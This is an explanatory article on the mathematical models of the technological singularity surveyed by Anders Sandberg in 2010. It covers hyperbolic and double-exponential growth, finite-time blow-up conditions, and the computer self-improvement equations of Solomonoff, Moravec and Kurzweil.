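# Mathematical models of the technological singularity surveyed around 2010

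## What the 2010 survey collected, and the growth terms it uses

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future period in which technology, particularly machine intelligence, improves so fast that human life as we know it could not continue. Most writing on the idea is in words, but some mathematicians, computer scientists and economists have written equations for it. *An overview of models of technological singularity*, a short 2010 paper by Anders Sandberg, who worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, collects these equations, along with attempts to fit them to historical data. Sandberg's main conclusions were that even small increasing returns, where doubling the inputs more than doubles the output, tend to produce very fast growth in a model, and that cheap copying of skilled minds does too. These minds could be AI systems or brain emulations, which are computer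 simulations of a human brain detailed enough to think and behave as the brain does.

The occasion was AGI-10, the third Conference on Artificial General Intelligence, held in Lugano, Switzerland, from 5 to 8 March 2010. The conference is for researchers who want to build AI with general intelligence at the human level and beyond. The programme lists Sandberg's talk as the first of five in the closing workshop, "Roadmaps to AGI and the Future of AGI".

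The survey has two later versions. In July 2011 Sandberg cut it to a few paragraphs in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, giving each family of models a sentence or two and dismissing the attempts to fit data by saying their usefulness is debatable. The abstract appeared on the blog of Eden, Moor and colleagues' *Singularity Hypotheses* (2013), a volume of essays and replies. The full survey reappeared as a chapter in More and Vita-More's *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), a collection of essays on the use of technology to change the human condition. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord, one of the people Sandberg thanked for comments in 2010, recommends this chapter for the earlier literature.

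Sandberg begins with two quotations. The older one comes from *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a memorial article by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. In a single sentence, Ulam recalls a conversation with his friend von Neumann about how technology kept advancing faster and seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam does not say which of them used the phrase.

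The other quotation, unlike Ulam's, describes a mechanism. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated 1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could do the same again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

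Neither passage contains an equation. To write one, a modeller has to decide which quantity is growing (knowledge, computer speed, population, economic output) and how its current level affects its further growth.

### Nine meanings of "singularity"

By 2010 the word "singularity" had acquired many meanings, which Sandberg considered unfortunate. He found nine in the literature and gave each a letter.

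| | Meaning | What happens | Proponents, according to Sandberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Ray Kurzweil, inventor and futurist |
| B | Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | Gary Flake, computer scientist |
| C | Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good; Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI theorist |
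| D | Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates minds smarter than human ones | The Singularity Institute, an AI research organisation |
| E | Prediction horizon | People can no longer predict the future from what they know now | Vernor Vinge, mathematician and novelist |
| F | Phase transition | A new form of organisation takes over, for example artificial minds that succeed humanity | Valentin Turchin and Francis Heylighen, cyberneticists |
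| G | Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes | Didier Sornette and Geoffrey West, physicists |
| H | Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve and passes from speeding up to slowing down | Theodore Modis, forecaster |
| I | Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some domain reaches infinity in finite time | Few, if any |

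Only meaning I requires anything to become infinite, and Sandberg found few people, if any, who think it plausible. He names one possible exception, the physicist Frank Tipler, whose Omega Point theory has infinite information at the final moment of a collapsing universe. Even in his theory, reaching that moment takes finite physical time but infinite subjective time, so nobody would experience anything after it.

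Critics have often taken the word "singularity" literally. They assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and dismiss the idea because nothing physical becomes infinite. This is a good objection to meaning I, but it does not apply to the other eight. Writers who favour the idea also cause confusion when they combine several meanings. Vinge's 1993 essay, which made the term popular, uses more than one. A steady acceleration of technology (A) might make the future unpredictable (E) or end in superintelligence (D), but it need not do either, so data that support A do not automatically support D or E. Some critics would rather abandon the word.

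The meanings also do not specify how widely or how quickly the change spreads. It could begin with one machine or a small group, or involve the whole economy. It could proceed at the speed of computers, hardware development, human lives or history.

Sandberg concentrated on growth, mainly A, B, C and G and to some extent H, and tagged each family of models and data with the relevant letters. Of the eighteen headings with letters, fourteen have an A, five have an I and none has a C. Sandberg remarks on the lack of models of an intelligence explosion (C). The five headings with an I (infinite progress) have it because their equations produce infinities. Hardly anyone believes in infinite progress, and the equations' users adopted them for other reasons.

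### The growth curves in numbers

Five kinds of growth recur in these models. In the table below, every curve starts at 1 and reaches 2 after two years. The numbers are invented for illustration, and *t* is time in years.

| Growth | Formula | Year 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.9 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 + t/2 | 1 | 1.50 | 2 | 2.50 | 2.95 | 3 | 5 |
| Exponential | 2^(t/2) | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 2.83 | 3.86 | 4 | 16 |
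| Double exponential | 2^(2^(t/2) − 1) | 1 | 1.33 | 2 | 3.55 | 7.28 | 8 | 32,768 |
| Hyperbolic | 4/(4 − t) | 1 | 1.33 | 2 | 4 | 40 | infinite | none |
| Logistic, ceiling 10 | 10/(1 + 9 × (2/3)^t) | 1 | 1.43 | 2 | 2.73 | 3.51 | 3.60 | 7.40 |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so the doubling time stays constant, at two years in the table. Money earning a fixed rate of compound interest grows exponentially.

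Growth is superexponential when the percentage growth rate keeps rising. One example is the double exponential curve, whose exponent grows exponentially. In the table, its growth rate starts at about 24% a year and doubles every two years. Its values soon become enormous but remain finite at every date.

Hyperbolic growth has the form C/(T − t), or a power of it, where C is a constant and T is a fixed date. As t approaches T, the denominator approaches zero and the value grows without limit. In the table, the growth rate starts at 25% a year, almost the same as for the double exponential. It reaches 50% after two years, 100% after three and 1,000% at year 3.9. At year 4 the formula divides by zero, and after that it gives negative numbers, which have no meaning here.

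The double exponential and hyperbolic rows agree to two decimal places at years 0, 1 and 2. Someone with only those three measurements could not tell whether the quantity was two years from becoming infinite or would stay finite forever.

Logistic growth follows an S-shaped curve. Sandberg writes its equation as

X′(t) = r(K − X(t))X(t)

where X is the quantity, X′ its rate of change, r a growth constant and K a ceiling. While X is small, the factor K − X is nearly constant and growth is close to exponential. As X approaches K, that factor goes to zero and growth stops. The change from speeding up to slowing down comes at half the ceiling, which the curve in the table reaches between years 5 and 6. This turning point is the singularity in meaning H.

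There is a general argument that exponential growth in anything physical must eventually end. Even a civilisation expanding in all directions at the speed of light reaches a volume proportional only to the cube of the elapsed time, which an exponential eventually exceeds. Sandberg thinks the case is less clear for knowledge. Physics limits how much information a region can store, but the limit for an object of one kilogram and one metre is around 10^43 bits, so in practice it rules out little besides infinite storage. Knowledge might still follow a logistic curve if the universe contains only a finite number of useful facts and each discovery makes the next one harder. Nobody knows whether knowledge has such an upper limit, K, or what its value would be.

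### How a quantity can reach infinity by a fixed date

The date T in hyperbolic growth is a finite-time singularity, or blow-up: a date at which the quantity in a model becomes infinite. It may seem odd that endless growth could fit into a limited time. Ord explains it with an example from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, who wrote about it in 1985. Suppose that computer speed doubles in two years and that machines then do the research which keeps the doublings coming. Researchers who run twice as fast need half as long, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on:

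2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 4 years

The sum never exceeds 4, because each doubling takes half of the remaining time. Two years remain after the first doubling, one year after the second and half a year after the third. Meanwhile, the level rises to 2, 4, 8 and then 16. This matches the hyperbolic row in the table, which is 2 at year 2, 4 at year 3 and would be 8 at year 3.5.

After ten doublings in this sequence, the level is 1,024 and about a day and a half remains before the blow-up. After twenty, the level is just over a million, two minutes remain, and the next doubling has to happen within one minute.

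Shrinking doubling times alone do not guarantee a blow-up. If they fell more slowly, as 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on (2 divided by the number of the doubling), their sum would eventually exceed any number of years. Growth would still be superexponential, but it would not become infinite at any finite date. A single test on the growth equation distinguishes the two cases, and the argument over several of the models depends on the result.

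Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. The usual view is that the equation describes part of the path well and stops being accurate some time before T. Sandberg makes the same point by comparison with theories of gravity, whose equations also contain infinities but remain useful away from them. This seems a fair defence of the equations, but it also weakens T as a predicted date, because we can't tell from the equation when it will fail or what will happen afterwards.

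### What the models are for

Sandberg values the surveyed models because a modeller has to state assumptions that would otherwise stay hidden. He does not present them as forecasts and, following Heylighen, warns against taking any of them too literally, since each keeps only the features its builder thinks important. A model's prediction may matter less than how it changes when someone alters an assumption. For example, someone who says that progress feeds on itself can leave the strength of the feedback vague, but an equation needs a number for that strength, which others can vary to see how the result changes.

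Sandberg applies the same reasoning to the complaint that singularity models assume technological determinism, the view that technology follows a fixed course whatever people decide. Population models also ignore individual decisions about having children, and nobody calls them biologically deterministic for it. He admits that technology may have enough freedom to depart from any simple curve, although he thinks large-scale trends have often been stable.

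The survey draws on four kinds of evidence. Some results are deduced from equations, which show what follows from an assumption but not whether it is true. Economic models add wages, investment and the price of machines. Other models are curves fitted to measured or estimated series, chiefly world population and economic output, and the rest are based on lists of historical milestones and the gaps between them. Both the fitted curves and the milestone lists assume that the singularity grows out of a large-scale process already under way, so Sandberg thinks such data can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon.

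## Single equations: what makes growth infinite in finite time

The simplest models in the survey contain one quantity, X, and one assumption about how its present level affects its growth. The usual equation is

X′ = gX^φ

where g is a positive constant and φ, the growth exponent, sets how strongly X feeds its own growth. With φ = 2, for example, doubling the level quadruples the amount added each year. Sandberg takes the equation from two economists, Hakenes and Irmen (2005), in *On the Long-Run Evolution of Technological Knowledge*, for whom X is technological knowledge.

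Dividing both sides by X gives the percentage growth rate, gX^(φ − 1). As X rises, this rate falls if φ is below 1, stays constant if φ equals 1, and rises if φ is above 1. Finding out whether X ever becomes infinite requires solving the equation.

### Solving the power-law equation

The first step is to put everything that contains X on one side:

dX/X^φ = g dt

Integrating from time 0, when the level is X₀, to time t gives, for any φ other than 1,

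(X^(1 − φ) − X₀^(1 − φ))/(1 − φ) = gt

and therefore

X(t) = [X₀^(1 − φ) + (1 − φ)gt]^(1/(1 − φ))

If φ is below 1, the square bracket grows steadily and X rises as a power of time. With φ = 1/2, a starting level of 1 and initial growth of 3% a year, the solution is (1 + 0.015t)², which reaches 6.25 after a century, when growth has slowed to 1.2% a year. X grows without limit, but any growing exponential eventually overtakes it.

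If φ equals 1, the formula above doesn't apply because it would divide by zero. The integral of dX/X is a logarithm, so the solution is X₀e^(gt), which is ordinary exponential growth. At 3% a year, X grows from 1 to about 20 in a century.

If φ is above 1, the term (1 − φ)gt is negative, so the bracket shrinks as time passes. Its outer exponent is negative too, which makes X one divided by a power of something that is heading for zero. X becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at

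T = 1/(r₀(φ − 1))

where r₀ is the initial growth rate, gX₀^(φ − 1). The hyperbolic curve tabulated earlier has φ = 2 and r₀ = 25% a year, which gives its blow-up at year 4. The next table applies the formula to a quantity that starts at 1 and grows by 3% a year at first.

| φ | Blow-up after | Level halfway to blow-up | Exponential at the same date | Level one year before blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
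| 2 | 33 years | 2 | 1.6 | 33 |
| 1.5 | 67 years | 4 | 2.7 | 4,400 |
| 1.1 | 333 years | 1,024 | 148 | 1.7 × 10^25 |

In all three rows, the growth rate has doubled to 6% by the halfway point. Weaker feedback delays the blow-up but doesn't prevent it, and X grows much more along the way.

The economist Robert Solow, a founder of modern growth theory, made a similar calculation for capital in *Perspectives on Growth Theory* (1994). In the model he examines, a country invests a fixed share of its output, and output depends on capital raised to some power. With an exponent of only 1.05, a country like Germany or France that invests a tenth of its output and produces about one unit of output per unit of capital would have infinite output in about 200 years. The formula above gives the same answer, because capital initially grows 10% a year. An exponent of 1.05 means that 20% more capital yields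 slightly over 21% more output, a difference that Solow thought might be too small to detect. The exponent would have to be 1.00001 to delay infinite output for a million years.

Solow criticized a group of growth models that need an exponent of exactly 1. If the exponent is slightly lower, growth peters out, and if it is slightly higher, output becomes infinite. He wrote that expecting the economy to have exactly the required value would take a belief in the tooth fairy.

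### A test for any growth equation

A power of X is only one way to describe feedback. In general the growth of X could be any positive function of its level, X′ = f(X). Climbing a small distance dX then takes a time dX/f(X), so the time needed to climb from X₀ all the way to infinity is

T = ∫ dX/f(X), taken from X₀ to infinity

X blows up at T if this integral is finite and stays finite at every date if it is infinite. Ichida (2026) states in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* that a finite integral is necessary and sufficient for blow-up, provided that f is positive and reasonably smooth above X₀. Mathematicians call this an Osgood-type condition, and Ord calls it the blow-up condition in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

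The integral is easier to picture as a sum of doubling times. With φ = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's example. With φ = 1.1, each takes about 93% as long. For every φ above 1, the doubling times shrink by a fixed ratio, so their sum is finite. An equation can avoid the blow-up only if its doubling times shrink more slowly than by a fixed ratio.

The test applies to f over its whole range. Suppose growth is exactly exponential until X reaches a trillion, and f then changes to a multiple of X². The integral is still finite, so X blows up, although no one could have predicted this from its early growth.

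Solving the equation numerically is a poor substitute for evaluating the integral. Starting X′ = X² at 1 and advancing in steps of 0.1 gives a value of 6.1 at time 1, when the true solution is infinite. *Numerical integration of blow-up problems on the basis of non-local transformations* (Polyanin and Shingareva, 2017) describes how standard methods fail on such equations. Some continue past the blow-up time and overflow a little later, which makes the failure hard to diagnose. Others produce negative values before the blow-up time.

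### Moravec's logarithms

The roboticist Hans Moravec explored the border between finite and infinite growth in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), a page of equations. It replaced a more confusing set from 1999 about computers that speed up their own development. Moravec had been surprised that changing the exponent from 1 to 2 was enough to produce a singularity, and wanted to see what happened with exponents in between.

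He wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n and started X at 1, which gives the solution (n/(n − t))^n, so X becomes infinite at t = n. As n increases, the exponent approaches 1 and the blow-up comes later, but it disappears only when the exponent equals 1.

Moravec then tried a function that grows faster than X but more slowly than any power of X above the first:

X′ = X(1 + log X)

Substituting u = 1 + log X, where log is the natural logarithm, gives u′ = X′/X = u. So u grows exponentially, and X is the double exponential exp(e^t − 1). Its doubling times shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a series whose sum grows without limit.

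Squaring the factor brings the blow-up back:

X′ = X(1 + log X)²

In terms of u, the equation is u′ = u², the power-law equation with φ = 2. Its solution is u = 1/(1 − t), so X is exp(t/(1 − t)) and blows up at t = 1. Leaving the 1 outside the square delays the blow-up to about t = 1.57.

| X′ | Growth | t = 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Exponential | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 | 2.72 | 7.39 |
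| X(1 + log X) | Double exponential | 1.91 | 4.30 | 5.43 | 5.57 | 595 |
| X(1 + log X)² | Blow-up | 2.72 | 8,103 | 10^43 | infinite | none |
| X² | Blow-up (hyperbolic) | 2 | 10 | 100 | infinite | none |

The last two equations blow up at the same moment, but the one with the squared logarithm gives far larger values just before then. The height of a curve is therefore a poor guide to whether it is about to become infinite. The solution of X′ = e^X that starts at zero also blows up at t = 1, yet X is still below 14 a millionth of a time unit earlier.

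Moravec next looked for the exact border between growth that stays finite and growth that becomes infinite in finite time, but did not find it. If lp(X) stands for 1 + log X, then a growth rate of X × lp(X) × lp(lp(X)) gives a triple exponential, which remains finite. Raising the last factor to any power above 1 produces a blow-up. Leaving that power at 1 and adding a further nested logarithm as a factor gives a quadruple exponential, which is also finite, and the same step can be repeated with each new factor. Moravec wondered about the function at the end of this sequence, which would be barely faster than linear and "only infinitesimally away from triggering a singularity".

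Growth can be superexponential without leading to a singularity. The two are easy to confuse because they coincide in the power-law equation, where every φ above 1 gives both. Ord accepts that equations of the form X′ = f(X) leave only a narrow range for superexponential growth without a singularity, though he does not think the range is empty. For example, if X is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log X because they benefit only weakly from one another's work, then X′ is proportional to X log X.

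Kurzweil made a similar argument in a discussion with Moravec and Vinge, quoted by Sandberg. A common rule of thumb says that the value of a network with n users is proportional to n². Kurzweil disagreed, because having twice as many people on the Internet did not make it twice as valuable to him. He thought its value to each user rose with log n, which makes the total n log n. If knowledge grows at a rate proportional to such a value, n² leads to a blow-up and n log n to a double exponential. Kurzweil had no measurements to decide between them. He thought data might justify a double exponential, and tentatively ruled out anything faster because infinite information seemed so unlikely.

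### What a ceiling changes

A limit on X removes the blow-up whatever the value of φ. The logistic equation has such a limit in its factor K − X. Close to the ceiling K, each halving of the remaining gap takes the same time as the last, so X approaches K without arriving. The same factor tames faster growth. In

X′ = gX^φ(1 − X/K)

the early path is almost the same as that of the unlimited power law, and X still never passes K.

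Logistic growth levels off only if the ceiling, K, stays fixed. In a population model, K is the number of people that the land can support, and farming, fossil fuels and vaccines have all raised it. The physicists Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, let K grow as a power of the population, K ∝ p^δ, where δ is greater than 1. K then grows faster than the population, its restraining effect becomes negligible, and the logistic equation reduces to p′ = rp^(1 + δ), whose solution becomes infinite in finite time.

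The physical limits in Sandberg's survey are harder to raise. Reachable space grows only as t³, which satisfies X′ = 3X^(2/3), so anything that needs space in proportion to its size must eventually behave as if φ were at most 2/3, even if its earlier growth was explosive. The limit on information is much looser. Storage could double about a hundred times from one terabyte before reaching the limit for an object of one kilogram and one metre.

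Ord points out that a maximum growth rate would prevent a blow-up without putting a ceiling on X, because growth would settle into an exponential.

The effect of a ceiling on X before X reaches it depends heavily on φ. The table below uses the equation with the factor (1 − X/K) and a ceiling K of 1,000. X again starts at 1, with initial growth of about 3% a year.

| | φ = 2 | φ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
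| Blow-up date without the ceiling | Year 33.3 | Year 333 |
| X reaches half the ceiling | Year 33.5 | Year 168 |
| Highest growth rate | 750% a year | 4.3% a year |

With φ = 2, the ceiling removes the infinity but changes little else. X rises from 100 to 990 in about six months, around the date when it would become infinite without the ceiling. With φ = 1.1, growth speeds up slightly for about 120 years and then dies away, with no sudden change.

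### The dispute over infinity

In *On the long-run evolution of technological knowledge* (*Economic Theory*, 2007), Hakenes and Irmen think a blow-up counts against a model. They follow Solow in holding that knowledge cannot become infinite in finite time, since with a standard production function this would mean infinite income per person. They also hold that knowledge should approach zero as one goes back indefinitely in time, but should not reach zero at any particular date.

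These conditions rule out every version of X′ = gX^φ except φ = 1. If φ is above 1, X becomes infinite at a finite time in the future, and if φ is below 1, X was zero at a finite time in the past. In the earlier example with φ = 1/2 and 3% growth, knowledge would have been zero only 67 years ago, and could have stayed at zero for any length of time before it started growing.

Sandberg reads the paper as concluding that only exponential growth is possible. This is accurate for the bare equation, but Hakenes and Irmen do not recommend φ = 1. They regard it as a coincidence that would almost never occur, and they show that it also fails once a growing population does the research, because some knowledge must then always have existed, even in the limit where there were no people. A plausible path then needs φ below 1 and one exact starting level. They conclude that the right equation may be hard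 to find.

Their two conditions are reasonable, but they allow many kinds of growth besides exponential. They amount to applying the integral test in both directions, and many equations that are not pure powers of X pass it. The logistic equation passes for any positive r and K. The power law with φ = 2 and a fixed ceiling also passes, although it grows explosively for most of its history. So does X′ = X(1 + log(1 + X)), whose growth is superexponential forever. None of the three needs specially chosen constants. Ruling out infinity therefore excludes the unlimited power law with φ above 1, but leaves open whether growth will be very fast.

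Sandberg objects to a different part of the argument, the assumption that a simple model must hold for all time. Hakenes and Irmen partly answer this objection by saying that a modeller who takes the starting level as given is implicitly assuming that something else governed growth until just before that date. Their point is fair against anyone who uses a single equation to explain the whole of history, as in some of the population models. It is weaker against someone who applies the equation to a few decades, and even a history of humanity does not need to extend into an infinite past.

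What X measures also matters. Infinite income is absurd, but Ord notes that some quantities, such as the average time between a machine's failures, can become infinite without anything strange happening. Suppose a machine fails at 10% of its tasks and this rate drops by one percentage point a year. After t years, the average number of tasks per failure is 100/(10 − t), which grows hyperbolically. It reaches 100 in year 9 and becomes infinite in year 10, when the machine stops making mistakes.

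Johansen and Sornette argue that the blow-up is informative because singularities, though they do not exist in reality, "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". They compare singularities with critical points in physics, such as those of phase transitions, which friction and the finite size of real systems always smooth out. One of their examples is a coin spinning to rest on a table. In the idealised theory, the coin rotates infinitely many times in a finite time. A real coin speeds up in much the same way until air drag and contact with the table stop it.

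This comparison, like Sandberg's with gravity, answers the claim that an equation that blows up must be useless. But physicists accept the singularities in theories of gravity because those theories have passed many tests elsewhere. Neither comparison can provide such evidence for a growth equation. Whether researchers can determine φ from data at all is a separate problem.

The stronger claim, that T marks an approaching change of regime, holds only for some values of φ. If φ = 2 and growth starts at 3% a year, X passes a million times its starting level 18 minutes before T, so almost any ceiling would produce an abrupt change close to T. If φ = 1.1, X passes the same level 84 years before T. With the lower ceiling of 1,000, growth would have all but stopped by T, in year 333, so that date would not mark a change of regime.

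## Equations for machines that speed up their own improvement

In a single growth equation, the modeller chooses the exponent φ, which sets the strength of the feedback. Ray Solomonoff, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil each tried to derive that strength instead, using equations that link two quantities. They modelled a loop in which people and computers do research that produces better computers.

### Solomonoff's machine researchers

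The oldest of these models is in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985). Solomonoff had attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting where artificial intelligence got its name, according to *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (Grace Solomonoff, 2026). He imagined a machine that solves problems about as well as a person in a few fields, including computer science. Training the first such machine would be expensive, but the next would cost very little because its owners could copy the first machine's memory into it. The number of machine researchers would then depend mainly on the price of hardware.

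Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, and let x be the computing power that one dollar buys. Both equal 1 at time zero, when the community is still entirely human and its human part stays the same size from then on. R is the yearly spending on machines. The two equations are

c′ = Rx

(ln x)′ = Ac

In the first equation, spending buys machine researchers, and buys more of them as computing gets cheaper. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers working on it.

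The constant A comes from the historical trend. If c stayed at 1, x would grow as e^(At). Solomonoff assumed that computing power per dollar doubles every four years, so e^(4A) = 2 and A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. When machines have doubled the community to c = 2, the doubling time falls to two years.

To combine the equations, write the second as x′ = Acx and replace Rx by c′:

x′ = Acc′/R

The right-hand side is the rate of change of Ac²/(2R). Integrating from time zero gives x − 1 = A(c² − 1)/(2R), and multiplying by R gives

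c′ = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

When c is large, this is almost exactly the power law with φ = 2. The square, which is in neither of Solomonoff's assumptions, appears because researchers make computing cheaper, and cheaper computing makes more researchers affordable.

By the integral test, c becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive R, however small. With R = 0, nobody buys machines and c stays at 1. Solomonoff gave dates for three levels of spending, which Sandberg repeats in his survey. An exact calculation gives slightly earlier ones. If 2R is larger than A, the integral is

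T = 2 arctan(k)/(Ak), where k = √(2R/A − 1)

and if 2R is smaller than A, it is

T = ln[(1 + m)/(1 − m)]/(Am), where m = √(1 − 2R/A)

| R | Blow-up according to Solomonoff | Blow-up from the integral |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 years | 4.52 years |
| 0.1 | 11.11 years | 11.00 years |
| 0.01 | 21.51 years | 21.38 years |

Solomonoff does not explain how he obtained his figures. He may have used a simple numerical method with steps of about a hundredth of a year, which would overshoot by roughly these amounts. The differences don't affect his argument.

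R = 1 means a year's spending, at time-zero prices, would buy machines equal to the whole human community. Cutting the budget by 99% delays the infinity by only 17 years. When R is very small, each further tenfold cut adds about 13 years, which is how long computers take to become ten times cheaper at the old rate.

Solomonoff estimated the middle case in dollars. He guessed that hardware with the computing power of one brain cost $10 million in 1985. He allowed ten thousand brains' worth for the community, which would have cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would reduce this to $100 million around 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on gives R = 0.1, which leads to infinity 11 years later.

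He thought infinity "a bit high" and expected the community to be at least 100 times its original size by that date. In the equation, c reaches 2 after 5.3 years, 10 after 9.8 years and 100 after 10.9 years, about six weeks before the blow-up. If computing power per dollar had kept doubling every four years regardless of the machines, c would be only about 4 by then.

Solomonoff, too, expected his equations to break down near the infinity, and he considered the continued fall in computing costs the critical assumption. It had held up to 1985 only because radically new technologies kept arriving, as vacuum tubes gave way to transistors and then to integrated circuits. He could see enough new technology coming for costs to fall by several more factors of ten, but he admitted that expecting them to fall further was only faith based on past performance.

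His equations depend heavily on this faith. By the time c reaches 100, x has risen about 8,700-fold. That is 13 doublings in 11 years, compared with fewer than three at the old pace. In the last year alone, x rises about a hundredfold. New kinds of hardware would have to go from idea to factory in weeks, but the model doesn't include manufacturing. It also leaves out diminishing returns to research and any minimum time for building a new generation of machines, either of which could change the outcome considerably.

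In an afterthought to the paper, Solomonoff revised two of his estimates. The hardware needed to match a brain might cost three to ten times more than he had assumed, but he had probably overestimated the machine needed to match the community by at least the same factor. Human scientists communicate slowly, mostly in words, whereas the parts of one large machine could exchange information quickly and in full detail. He therefore expected a machine with n times the capacity to be far more than n times as productive. This would strengthen the feedback, but he did not include it in the equations.

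### Moravec's knowledge and speed

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, left out money and modeled two quantities: world knowledge, W, and the speed and memory of computers, V. He assumed that each added unit of knowledge multiplies V by a fixed factor, and chose his units so that V = exp(W).

Since V is an exponential of W, its percentage growth rate equals W′, the rate at which knowledge accumulates. Moravec considered three possible sources of new knowledge.

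| Who produces knowledge | W′ | V | t = −5 | −2 | −1 | −0.1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | 1 | e^t | 0.0067 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Computers alone | V | −1/t | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1 | 10 | infinite |
| Both | 1 + V | 1/(e^(−t) − 1) | 0.0068 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 9.5 | infinite |

A constant number of people working at a steady pace make computing power, V, grow exponentially. This is Moore's law, the observed regular doubling of chip power. If computers do all the research, V′ = V² and V grows hyperbolically.

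Moravec thought the combined case was the most realistic. At t = −5 it differs from Moore's law by less than 1%, because computers still contribute almost nothing. They match the human contribution when V reaches 1, at t = −0.69. V becomes infinite 0.69 units later, which is exactly one doubling time of the old Moore's law. If that doubling time were two years, V would become infinite two years after computers matched people. In Solomonoff's middle case, where someone has to buy the machines, the interval from matching people to infinity is 5.7 years, or almost one and a half of the old doubling times.

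Moravec considered V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic". In this equation, innovations are independent, so a better algorithm, a better chip layout and a smaller transistor each multiply the benefit of the others. But new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, and searching through more knowledge may take more computation.

He therefore tried weaker links between knowledge and speed. Replacing W in the exponent by its square root, or even its fourth root, still gives a singularity. So does V = W², for which he had a rough justification: the power of each computer might grow in proportion to knowledge, and the number of computers might do the same. Adding the constant human contribution gives

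W′ = W² + 1

whose solution, starting from W = 0, is tan(t), and this becomes infinite at t = π/2, or about 1.57. With V = W the infinity disappears, and knowledge grows exponentially. The border lies somewhere between W and W², the gap that his 2003 equations explored.

### Kurzweil's double exponential

Ray Kurzweil derived a different kind of growth from similar assumptions. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that an evolutionary process, biological or technological, speeds up because it uses the more capable methods from one stage to create the next. The mathematics appears in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*.

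Kurzweil's V is computing power per unit of cost, and his W is knowledge of how to design and build computers. He assumed that each drives the other in simple proportion:

V = c₁W and W′ = c₂V

This gives W′ = c₁c₂W, so both quantities grow exponentially. He then added the resources that society devotes to computing, N, and assumed that these also grow exponentially, N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to both computing power and resources:

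W′ = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

Dividing by W shows that the percentage growth rate itself rises exponentially. Integrating it from a starting level W₀ gives

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)]

This is a double exponential.

The result depends on N growing by itself. Sandberg saw no reason it should, because knowledge about computers makes the economy richer, and the economy pays for the computers. He argued that any positive feedback from W to N would bring back the power law with φ above 1 and its finite-time singularity.

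An invented example shows how much this choice matters. Knowledge starts at 1 and initially grows by 10% a year, and its growth rate is proportional to N. In the lower two rows of the table, N also initially grows by 5% a year.

| Resources, N | Year 5 | 10 | 15 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.65 | 2.72 | 4.48 | 6.69 | 7.39 |
| Grow 5% a year regardless | 1.76 | 3.66 | 9.34 | 23.8 | 31.1 |
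| Grow as the square root of W | 1.78 | 4 | 16 | 400 | infinite |

For the first five years, the lower two rows differ by about 1%. By year 20, knowledge is infinite in one and about 31 in the other.

Sandberg's objection is sound, but "any positive feedback" goes slightly too far. Suppose that N grows only with the logarithm of knowledge, as 1 + ½ log W. N again starts by growing 5% a year, and the solution is exactly the same double exponential as in the middle row. So Kurzweil can let knowledge increase the resources without a blow-up, provided that the feedback is as weak as a logarithm. The appendix contains a version of this as an alternative derivation, W′ = W + W log W, in which the logarithm comes from Kurzweil's estimate of the value of a network.

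### Can theory justify an exponent above 1?

In the 2003 discussion with Moravec and Vinge that produced the network estimate, Kurzweil said he found it difficult to justify theoretically a growth rate equal to knowledge raised to a power greater than 1. Moravec already had a theoretical reason for the power 2, which was that knowledge makes computers both better and more numerous. Solomonoff's equations supply another, in which a larger community lowers the price of its own expansion. Both reasons may be wrong, but they do explain how computer research could speed itself up. Kurzweil's n log n instead describes a network's value to its users, which may differ from how much it speeds up their discoveries.

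Kurzweil's appendix also contains an argument for stronger feedback. He calls it conservative to assume that speed (V) is proportional to knowledge (W), because innovations generally multiply computing power. His examples are the CMOS design for circuits and better algorithms, much the same ones Moravec had given for V = exp(W). If V grew as a power of W even slightly greater than 1, φ would exceed 1. Kurzweil still rejects any such power, because matter and energy are apparently finite and because, in his view, the data match a double exponential.

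Finite resources imply only a ceiling on knowledge, which does little to slow the growth below it if φ = 2.

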